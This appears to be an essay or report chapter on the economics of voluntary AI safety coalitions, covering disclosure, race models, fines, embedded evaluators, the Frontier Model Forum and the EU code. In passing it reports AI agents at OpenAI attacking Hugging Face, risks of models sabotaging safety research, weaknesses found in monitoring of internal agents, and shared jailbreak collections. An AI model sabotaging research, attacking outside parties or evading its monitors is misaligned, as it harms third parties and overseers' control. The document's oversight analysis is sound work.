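Suppose developers' safety quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible. If nobody discloses, outsiders assume everyone is average, at 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by proving its quality. The average of those still silent falls to 25, so every developer above 25 discloses too. The next average is 12.5, and the process continues until only a developer at 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing.

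Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure in 1983, such as the help it gives to competitors. Let the cost be c, and suppose that developers with quality below some cutoff t stay silent. Outsiders assume that a silent developer is average among the silent, at t/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way, so

t − c = t/2

which gives t = 2c. At a cost of 10, developers below 20 stay silent. At a cost of 30, the cutoff rises to 60, and a developer with a quality of 59 keeps quiet even though outsiders then rate it at 30. Once the cost reaches 50, nobody discloses.

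None of the three economists was writing about AI, so treating joining a coalition as disclosure and abstaining as silence is an inference. If the comparison holds, a developer with valuable secrets may stay out even if its safety work is good. Abstaining is a worse sign when the coalition asks for little that a rival could use, or when the developer has few secrets worth protecting.

Outsiders often can't tell how valuable a developer's secrets are, and this gives weaker developers some cover. Suppose that disclosure does 10 units of harm to half the developers and 30 to the other half, and that outsiders can't tell which is which. The average quality of silent developers is then about 22. Developers with few secrets stay silent up to a quality of 32, instead of 20 if outsiders could tell the groups apart, because they may be mistaken for developers with valuable secrets. Those with valuable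 secrets start to disclose at 52 instead of 60, because outsiders now think less of their silence. An evaluator that made disclosure nearly harmless for everyone would make this cover harder to find.

The theory also assumes that outsiders know the developer has something to disclose. A company that never tests its model for dangerous abilities can truthfully say it has no results. If outsiders judge it less harshly for missing results than for bad ones, it has a reason not to test. A promise to publish results is therefore worth much more when the company also promises to run the tests.

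Outsiders rarely see what a developer has held back, but METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The private version included examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how monitoring had responded, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). After reading these examples, METR's reviewers judged that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They recommended publishing four of the withheld points.

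According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public and private versions of the report also differed on research speed. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

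In both cases the withheld material was less reassuring than the published text, as a suspicious reader of Grossman and Milgrom would expect. But the differences were modest, and METR accepted the company's main conclusion each time. Anthropic had also chosen to show the private version to a critic, which a company with a lot to hide would be less likely to do.

### Whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer

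Disclosure can also change how fast developers race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

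A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If everyone's capabilities are public, the size of the leading team's lead limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. Suppose the lead is d and the leader chooses safety level s. The second team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − d, for a payoff of about s − d. Letting the leader win gives the second team (1 − e)s, so it stays back as long as s is no more than d/e. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6 if e is 0.5, but only 0.3 if e is 1.

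The table compares three levels of knowledge for two teams, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and some maximum m.

| What each team knows | Safety the winner chooses (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, e = 1 and m = 2 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 and m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | m/2e | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability, k | k/(1 + e) | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | d/e | 42% | 42% |

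Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that information increases the danger, and this holds when enmity (e) is 1. A team that doesn't know its own strength can't tell whether cutting corners would win the race. Once the teams know their own strength, the weaker one sees that it must take risks to win, and the stronger one takes risks to stay ahead. But when e = 0.5, publishing both teams' capabilities lowers the chance of disaster from 56 to 42 percent. A team that learns it is far enough ahead can slow down, and with less enmity even a fairly small lead is enough.

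*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a dangerous military technology. In the model, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while those that discover they are close have more reason to cut corners on safety. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reviews such models and reports that making capabilities public reduces risk except when rivalry is intense and skimping on safety almost guarantees a win.

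American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so publishing exact capabilities might intensify the race among them. Publishing evidence of a wide gap could make the leader race less, but the follower would also learn that it is losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option.

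Developers cannot hide their progress for long, because customers and competitors can test a model as soon as it is released. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which rivals observe a company's internal capabilities only after a delay. Secrecy therefore hides the newest work, which a coalition with a limit on the pace of development would most need to check.

These models concern knowledge of capabilities. A coalition could ask members for evidence that they had carried out their safety tests, but let them keep their AI systems' other scores private. That would help members trust each other's promises while revealing less about who was ahead. The separation is imperfect, because tests for dangerous abilities also measure how capable a system is.

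### Fines that honest developers would accept

Barrett's argument that whatever deters leaving also deters cheating assumes that members can see the cheating. When they can't see it reliably, a coalition needs a separate penalty for breaches. The penalty also affects who joins, because an honest developer has to expect that inspectors might punish it by mistake.

Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability p and wrongly find an honest member guilty with probability q. The fine is F. Cheating gains a member G, after subtracting the cost of hiding it, and joining is worth J to an honest developer before any fines. Honest behaviour costs a member qF in expected fines, while cheating costs it pF. A member will therefore keep the rules if

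(p − q)F > G

and an honest developer will join if

qF < J

Together these conditions set a floor and a ceiling for the fine:

G/(p − q) < F < J/q

Better detection widens this window. Catching more cheats lowers the floor. Making fewer false accusations lowers the floor and raises the ceiling.

In the six-developer game, for example, suppose the agreement takes effect only if all six join, and the others would in fact abandon it if one refused. An honest developer then earns 18 by joining and 5.5 by refusing, so J is 12.5. A member that secretly supplies one unit of safety earns 30.5 instead of 18, so G is also 12.5. The probabilities in the table are invented.

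| Chance of catching a cheat (p) | Chance of punishing an honest member (q) | Fine must be above | Fine must be below | Does any fine work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 10% | 250 | 125 | No |
| 50% | 10% | 31 | 125 | Yes |
| 90% | 10% | 16 | 125 | Yes |
| 50% | 2% | 26 | 625 | Yes |

When inspectors catch only 15 percent of cheats, any fine large enough to deter cheating also drives honest developers away. The coalition therefore has to improve its inspections before it can set a fine that works.

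The window of workable fines is much narrower if a developer expects the others to go ahead without it. If it sees a 50 percent chance of that, refusing is worth 15.5, and J falls from 12.5 to 2.5. If inspectors also wrongly punish 10 percent of honest members, developers will not accept a fine above 25. A fine of 25 is too low to deter cheating when inspectors catch half of all cheats, but high enough when they catch 90 percent. If the others are certain to go ahead, refusing is worth 25.5, and the developer will not join whatever the fine, however good the inspections are.

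Young assumes that an audit detects a breach 80 percent of the time. If inspectors audited each member in only half of the periods, they would catch 40 percent of breaches, and with the same 10 percent rate of false accusations, the fine in the example would have to exceed about 42. More frequent audits would lower this minimum, but each one also gives outsiders another look at a developer's secrets. A developer that loses something in every audit has a smaller J, so extra audits can lower the maximum fine as well as the minimum.

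How clearly the coalition writes its rules also matters. An inspector can check with little risk of error whether a company tested a model for four weeks. But whether its safeguards are "adequate" is a matter of judgement, and an inspector could easily find an honest company in breach. Vague rules therefore raise q and deter careful developers as well as careless ones.

Voluntary coalitions also have trouble collecting fines. A member that owes a fine of 31 can leave instead of paying, and keep what it gained by cheating. The penalty has to be one that a member can't escape by leaving, such as a damaged reputation or the loss of a deposit paid in advance. None of the five coalitions takes deposits, so damage to reputation is probably their main penalty. It works only if somebody credible can tell the public what happened.

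### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI made the most ambitious attempt to provide such a witness in September 2026, when each promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. According to ABC News, Amodei's plan included offices, access badges and company laptops. The two companies have since made progress on their promises at different speeds.

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained that embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, which an evaluator who tests only a finished model can't do.

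In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this access. The team has six members, according to 春夏冬, and can use internal tools roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and information about its models' architecture. It reasons that evaluators will also work with other companies and might accidentally leak architectural details, which seldom matter for judging risk. It can approve exceptions when those details do matter. The six work separately from the rest of METR.

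Anthropic divides outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier see only what a narrow investigation requires and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Those in the highest tier, which so far includes only METR, have employee-like access and can also publish without approval.

Even with METR, Anthropic keeps some control over what the public learns. It cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company decides what falls into those categories. METR may disclose how much access it had, which gives readers a way to notice if Anthropic abuses its power to redact, although they would have to take METR's word for what was missing.

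METR's publications in the autumn of 2026 did not fully test these terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They were fairly critical, agreeing that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and giving little credit to safeguards or training. For the two reports of 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had described in October.

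Payment is another weak point. Anthropic's definition of independence requires that an evaluator not depend on the company financially, yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It says a pooled fund or government money should eventually pay for this work, but neither exists yet. An evaluator with its own money has less to lose by publishing unwelcome findings, and METR and other nonprofits are discussing trials in which they would use their own funds. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

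Access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation either. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators also need the right expertise, and that results are hard to compare when their methods differ. A coalition that relied on embedded evaluators would need them to apply the same tests to every member. Otherwise, a company with a strict evaluator would look worse than a rival with a lenient one. In the fine example, uneven standards would raise q for some members and lower p for others.

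OpenAI has given METR access through separate projects. METR evaluated one of its models before release in June and investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, also spent three weeks testing the company's system for monitoring its internal agents, and in October METR published the weaknesses they found. METR had done a similar test at Anthropic in March. These projects are serious scrutiny, but the company chooses when each one starts and what it covers, while a permanent team can follow up on whatever it notices.

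Both companies accepted this scrutiny without knowing whether their rivals would follow, which makes these among the commercially riskier safety promises of 2026. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. A company that has already let evaluators in would gain from such a law, because its rivals would have to reveal as much as it does.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

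Outside evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them frankly. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also METR's technical contact during its independent inquiry. Wang was a program manager.

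OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust that its work required. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations of its information policies, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. In a later statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the specific grounds.

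The three gave a different account in a joint letter and in separate posts. Korbak said he was told, only verbally, that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting work and had failed to remove when Wang asked. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

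They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to The Information. In their letter, they said they feared the company might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. The dismissals did not prevent the publication of METR's report on OpenAI's monitoring, which appeared three weeks after the news of them. It is harder to tell whether employees have since become more guarded with evaluators.

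Outsiders can't settle the dispute with what either side has published. A company that shares secrets with an evaluator needs rules about who may pass on what. OpenAI may have enforced such rules fairly, or it may have used them to get rid of people whose openness had become inconvenient. The missing details are weak evidence for either explanation, since employers often keep the grounds for a dismissal private even when those grounds are good.

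For a safety coalition, the dismissals' effect on other employees may matter more than whether OpenAI was right. Staff know about training runs and skipped tests that an inspector might never find, so a breach is more likely to be caught if they are willing to speak. If they conclude that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, that chance falls, even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss all three. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing with each evaluator on what employees may share, so that employees could check the rules before answering a question.

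## Benefits reserved for members

A developer that joins a safety coalition may lose business to outsiders, reveal secrets to evaluators and pay for safety work that protects everyone. The coalition can make up for these drawbacks with club benefits, which are benefits it can withhold from outsiders. Safety itself is seldom a club benefit, because outsiders enjoy it too.

### Clubs, tariffs and the ozone treaty

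The economist James Buchanan set out the basic theory in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). It concerns goods, such as a swimming pool, that a group can share while keeping others out. Each new member reduces everyone's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. If the pool costs 36 to run and each swimmer loses 1 for every person in it, each of n members bears 36/n + n. This is lowest with six members, so the club has no reason to admit a seventh.

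When AI companies share confidential warnings, each new member raises the risk of a leak, much as each new member of a club adds to crowding. The members may therefore want to stop admitting companies well before every frontier developer has joined, even though a safety coalition needs the remaining ones.

William Nordhaus applied the idea to climate treaties in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would adopt a common carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated 15 world regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club that made substantial cuts was stable. With a tariff of a few percent, all or nearly all regions joined at the lower carbon prices. At $100 a ton, even the highest tariff left many regions out, because cutting emissions that far would have cost them more than the lost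 trade.

A tariff is also a more believable threat than disbanding, because a small one raises revenue for the countries that charge it. It works less well if outsiders retaliate with their own.

The Montreal Protocol is the standard real case. It barred members from trading ozone-destroying chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and from importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, outsiders lost more suppliers and customers, so staying out became more expensive. The trade restrictions probably don't fully explain the treaty's nearly universal membership, though. In 1990 members also agreed to create a fund to help poorer countries replace the chemicals, and China and India joined after that.

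### What it costs to hold six developers together

In the six-developer game, suppose that each member receives a benefit worth B and outsiders receive nothing. A member of a coalition of k developers will stay if B at least covers what it would gain by leaving, which means

B ≥ (k − 1)(k − 3)/2

| Members | Benefit each member needs | Cost of giving it to all members | Total payoff for all six, before benefits |
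|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 75 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 93 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 45 | 108 |

The last members need the largest benefits to join because each developer must do more in a larger coalition, and the effort saved by leaving grows faster than the safety lost. The coalition can't give the sixth developer a benefit of 7.5 and the others less, because all six are identical and any of them could threaten to leave.

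Going from five members to six therefore adds 25 to the cost of the benefits but only 15 to the developers' total payoff. A government paying for the benefits might reasonably stop at five, unless it also counted the safety of people outside the industry. Rivalry raises the cost further. If each outsider takes 0.5 from each member, every member needs another 2.5 in benefits, whatever the size of the coalition.

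A penalty of 7.5 on outsiders would keep all six in the coalition as well as a reward of 7.5 for each member. If the penalty works, nobody incurs it, while the reward has to go to all six members, for a total of 45. This is much of the appeal of tariffs and trade bans. But AI companies can't impose tariffs on one another, so a coalition without a government behind it can mostly only withhold what its members know or make.

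Some benefits grow with the membership. If every developer has information worth 1.5 to each of the others, six members get 7.5 each, exactly what they need. Three members get 3 each and five get 6, more than they need, so the coalition can grow one company at a time without any member regretting joining. If the information is worth only 1, the coalition stops growing at five members. Exchanging information is a promising basis for a coalition if its members have enough to share.

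### The Frontier Model Forum

Of the five coalitions, the Frontier Model Forum is the closest to a club. According to its *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, and have review processes that may delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research and promise to take part in the Forum's work and help fund it for at least three years.

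A developer can be most of a year behind the leaders and still meet the Frontier Model Forum's capability requirement for membership. For membership purposes, the Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Most estimates put the best Chinese models three to ten months behind, so their developers would probably meet this requirement.

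Yet the Forum has not grown since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which its executive director gave to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026, lists the same six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list does not include SpaceX, Nvidia, Mistral or any Chinese developer.

Some companies outside the Frontier Model Forum might fail its requirement for a record of safety. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which is a member. That doesn't establish whether the Forum turned these companies away or they never applied. Money is an unlikely reason for staying out. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) reports operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year. Even if the six members supplied all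 of it, they would have paid an average of $500,000 each, which is very little for companies that train frontier models.

The Forum's main club benefit is an agreement to share information, which its members signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists what it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards
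- threats, such as the identity and methods of people who try to break into models or tamper with them
- dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons or carry out advanced cyberattacks

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. This is the Forum's own account, and it doesn't mention any attack that a shared warning stopped, so the exchange's value to a member is hard to judge.

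Members have since used the Forum to protect their commercial interests. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors' attempts to copy their models by distillation. This may also help explain why the Forum has no Chinese members, since it would be awkward to plan defences against copying in front of the companies accused of it. Competition law could limit such cooperation. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on copying would be especially valuable.

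Much of the Forum's other work benefits outsiders as well as members. Its founders and several philanthropists set up a $12 million AI Safety Fund, which gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported a 322-question test of how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work with viruses. Regulators, academic researchers and companies' safety teams can all use it. This is probably some of the most useful work the Forum has supported, but it gives a developer no reason to join.

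### Which benefits a leading developer needs

A benefit can attract a leading developer only if the coalition can keep it from outsiders and the developer can't easily get it alone. Few of the benefits usually proposed meet both conditions.

| Benefit | Can the coalition exclude outsiders? | Does a leading developer need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about threats | Yes | Somewhat; it sees many attacks itself |
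| Help against copying | Partly | Yes, since it has the most to copy |
| A voice in standards | Yes, while members are writing them | Somewhat; it has other ways to influence rules |
| Reputation | Barely | Little; outsiders judge it on its own conduct |
| Recruitment | Barely | Yes, but its own practices matter more |
| Access to government | No | No; officials already seek it out |

Warnings about threats meet both criteria fairly well, because an attacker who fails against one company can try the next. Help against copying may matter even more to a leader, although outsiders get part of the benefit. If the Forum's members slow Chinese developers, SpaceX also faces weaker competition, even though it hasn't joined.

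Withholding warnings from non-members can harm the public, because a developer that hasn't heard about a jailbreak can't fix it. The Frontier Model Forum intends to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. This should make AI safer, but it also removes a reason to join. In the six-developer game, a coalition of five is stable when only members receive information worth 4 to each of them. If the sixth developer also receives it, the coalition shrinks to three, and the total payoff, excluding the value of the information, falls from 93 to 57. The real effect would probably be much smaller, since the Forum's members have other reasons to stay. Still, a safety coalition would do better to rely on benefits it can withhold without putting the public at risk.

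A say in setting standards is easier to reserve for members. Each of the six companies has a seat on the Forum's board, and the Forum has published what it describes as an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological capabilities require extra safeguards. If regulators adopt such a threshold, outsiders will have to meet a standard they had no part in writing. But large companies have other ways to gain influence. Politico's sources described Meta's chief executive as the chief architect of the White House accord of September 2026.

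Reputation depends mainly on what each company does. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, but it had joined the Forum well before then, so membership alone can't account for the change. Recruitment is similar. Amodei's story about new recruits concerned particular practices at Anthropic, which any company could adopt without joining a coalition.

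Access to government is the weakest candidate for a benefit reserved for members. Axios (2026) reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that US officials would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under new agreements, although xAI has never joined the Forum. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Nvidia, also not a member, attended an August White House meeting about reviewing frontier models. Officials want to talk to any company that has powerful models or makes the chips for them.

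The Forum therefore gives a leading developer some useful benefits and requires little in return. Its entry criteria call for review processes that *may* delay a release, but they don't set a level of risk at which a member must delay one. Six competitors have stayed in for over two years, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the same benefits could keep them following rules that cost a lot of money.

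### Stronger benefits and who could supply them

The most ambitious proposals rely on computing power. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposed treaties in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most would regulate models by the computing power used to train them. One practical attraction of this approach is that suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, whereas an idea can spread to everyone once a few people know it.

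*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition of states led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, slightly less than many near-frontier models of 2025 required, and put large groups of chips under inspection. Members would keep access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In a related post, the group behind the proposal, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, suggests that poorer members could use the coalition's supervised computing clusters and receive technical help. Non-members would lose access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of non-members' AI services.

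A threat to cut off outsiders' supply of advanced AI chips would be serious because so few companies can make them. American companies design most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print their smallest features. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so an outsider that couldn't replace them would fall further behind each year.

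The burden of membership follows a different pattern here than in the six-developer game. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects monitoring to be most expensive at the start, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work. If the founding powers take on that burden, joining is easier for later members, who also have more to lose by staying out because the coalition controls more of the supply. As in the ozone treaty, the last members might then be the easiest to attract. This depends on the United States and China both joining first, which is the hardest part, and the team acknowledges in its proposal that the political will doesn't yet exist.

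A coalition of AI developers could not supply these benefits. It has no power over exports, and if its members jointly pressed Nvidia to refuse chips to a rival, competition authorities would probably investigate. Access to computing power would also do little to attract a leading American developer that already has plenty. It would appeal more to Chinese developers, which US export controls have left short of chips. But if they used the chips to train stronger models, the American lead would shrink, so American companies would presumably insist on supervision to prevent that use.

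Developers could pool their own research, but the leader would gain the least. Suppose that in a group of six, the leader's research is worth 5 to each of the others and each follower's research is worth 1. If they pool everything, each follower receives 9 (5 from the leader and 1 from each of the other four followers), while the leader receives 5 and helps its competitors catch up. Sharing safety research is less of a problem for the leader, but keeping it from outsiders endangers the public, just as withholding a warning does.

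Governments can offer benefits that cost companies nothing, such as the lighter supervision promised to signatories of the EU code. Nolan reported that under the US government's framework for reviewing frontier models, certain "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful models, though officials have not published the list. Early access could be very valuable to a company that defends computer networks, but a developer with a comparable model of its own would gain much less.

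### Do members profit at outsiders' expense?

The companies best placed to design club benefits also have the most to gain from weakening their competitors. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint organization. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

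The planned standards authority for frontier AI is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. US law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that loses its membership can lose its business, but an AI developer could ignore the new authority and keep selling.

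Such a body could still become a barrier to smaller companies. Suppose certification costs $20 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20 percent for one with $100 million. If large customers begin to require certification, the smaller company may give up, and members would gain its customers whether or not certification had made anyone safer. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that critics have raised this concern about the planned authority, particularly on behalf of developers of open models.

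Smaller developers have a similar complaint about the government's review framework, which officials discussed with only a handful of companies. Nolan reported fears that customers would prefer closed models that the government had approved. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. This could hurt their developers if customers favor approved models, or help them by sparing them a review of up to 30 days. The rules remain secret, so nobody can say which effect will be larger.

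Defenders of such bodies can reply that a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it, so exempting small companies would leave a gap in any safety agreement. Most small companies never build a frontier model, so rules that apply only above a high level of capability don't affect them. Some opposition has also come from large companies. 李 reports that an earlier plan for a body with federal involvement stalled after public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who lead two of the industry's largest companies.

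The reply is convincing for most small companies but weaker for the few that matter most to competition. A capability threshold exempts a small developer until its models match the leaders', which is when it most threatens them. Scaling fees and audits to a company's size and giving newcomers a vote on the standards would help.

A benefit reserved for members can hold a coalition together whether it creates new value or takes value from holdouts. In the six-developer game with five members, the one holdout earns 25.5 and would earn 18 if it joined. If the members create a new benefit worth 7.5 to each member, the holdout gets 25.5 whether it stays out or joins. If they instead take 7.5 of its business for as long as it stays out, it gets 18 either way. Both methods remove its reason to stay out, but the second leaves it 7.5 worse off.

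Penalizing a holdout isn't always unfair, because it has benefited from the members' safety work. Without any coalition, the holdout would earn 5.5. A penalty of up to 20 takes back some or all of what it gained from that work, and a larger one leaves it worse off than if the coalition had never existed. For a small company that gains little from others' safety work, a much smaller penalty is enough to leave it worse off.

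The actual payoffs of membership cannot be observed directly, but benefits differ in how their value would change if every developer joined. Warnings about jailbreaks would become more useful because more companies would contribute them. A seal of approval that wins customers from unapproved rivals would lose most of its value because no such rivals would remain. Members that rely on benefits like the seal have a reason to turn away qualified applicants.

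The Forum's unchanged membership doesn't show which kind of benefit its members value more, since they could also be worried about leaks, or nobody may have applied. A body that writes public standards has fewer secrets to protect, so it has less excuse for excluding companies. The new authority has not yet settled its membership rules, and 李 reports that its first round of assessments is not expected to cover Meta and many developers of open models. That spares them the cost for now. But if the founders write the standards without them and later apply those standards to them, the smaller companies' suspicions will look much more reasonable.

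## How law changes the choice to join

A government can fine a developer for ignoring its rules, but a standards body run by AI companies can't. Law can therefore make it expensive to stay out of a safety coalition, and the EU's code of practice is an example. Law can also make joining risky. American antitrust law, for instance, prohibits some agreements between competitors even when their purpose is safety.

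### A legal minimum

The simplest law would require every developer to supply a minimum amount of safety. Suppose the minimum in the six-developer game is m units, and developers can still form a coalition to do more. A member that leaves a coalition of k members can then cut its effort from k units only to m, instead of to 1. It saves less by leaving, so larger coalitions hold together.

| Legal minimum per developer | Largest stable coalition | Total payoff from the law alone | Total payoff with the coalition |
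|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (what each would do anyway) | 3 | 33 | 57 |
| 2 | 3 | 60 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 81 | 91 |
| 4 | 5 | 96 | 103.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 105 | 108 |

A higher minimum makes the coalition larger but leaves less for it to contribute. As the minimum rises from 1 to 5, membership grows from three to six, and the coalition's own contribution falls from 24 to 3.

The example assumes that the government knows how much safety to require and can enforce it. A government that knew six units were best and could enforce it wouldn't need a coalition. In practice, legislators can't write detailed rules for AI models years in advance. The EU put general duties into law and left much of the detail to a voluntary code.

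### What signing the EU code changes

The AI Act binds signatories and non-signatories alike. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the main duties of companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. These companies must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Those that offer the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to trigger these extra duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

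Signing the code is one way for a company to show that it meets its duties, and the European Commission says that the code creates no new ones. If that is right, signatories get an easier way to prove that they meet the legal minimum but, unlike the coalition in the table, don't promise to exceed it.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how the Commission's AI Office treats signatories and non-signatories differently. The office concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the code. It also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A company that doesn't sign must find its own way to comply, report it to the AI Office and explain why it is sufficient, which it could do by comparing its measures with those in the code (a gap analysis). It may also receive more requests for information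 and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what it is doing.

In most safety coalitions, members disclose more than outsiders do. Here, a developer that stays out may have to disclose more than one that joins, though to a regulator and not to its rivals.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (TIC's en la Web, *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, 2026).

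Signatories and non-signatories face the same maximum fine, so signing matters only if it changes the chance of having to pay. For a company with a turnover of €100 billion, the maximum fine of 3 percent is €3 billion. If signing lowered the chance of that fine by one percentage point, it would save the company €30 million on average. For a company with a turnover of €500 million, the same reduction would save €150,000. By this calculation, the largest companies have the most reason to sign.

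The law also removes most of the opportunity to free-ride. If the Commission enforces the Act, a company that refuses to sign still has to do the safety work, and so do its rivals in Europe. The participation condition then becomes mainly a comparison between two ways of proving compliance. A developer should sign unless the code requires more than the Act does or signing makes a fine more likely.

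### Joining one chapter at a time

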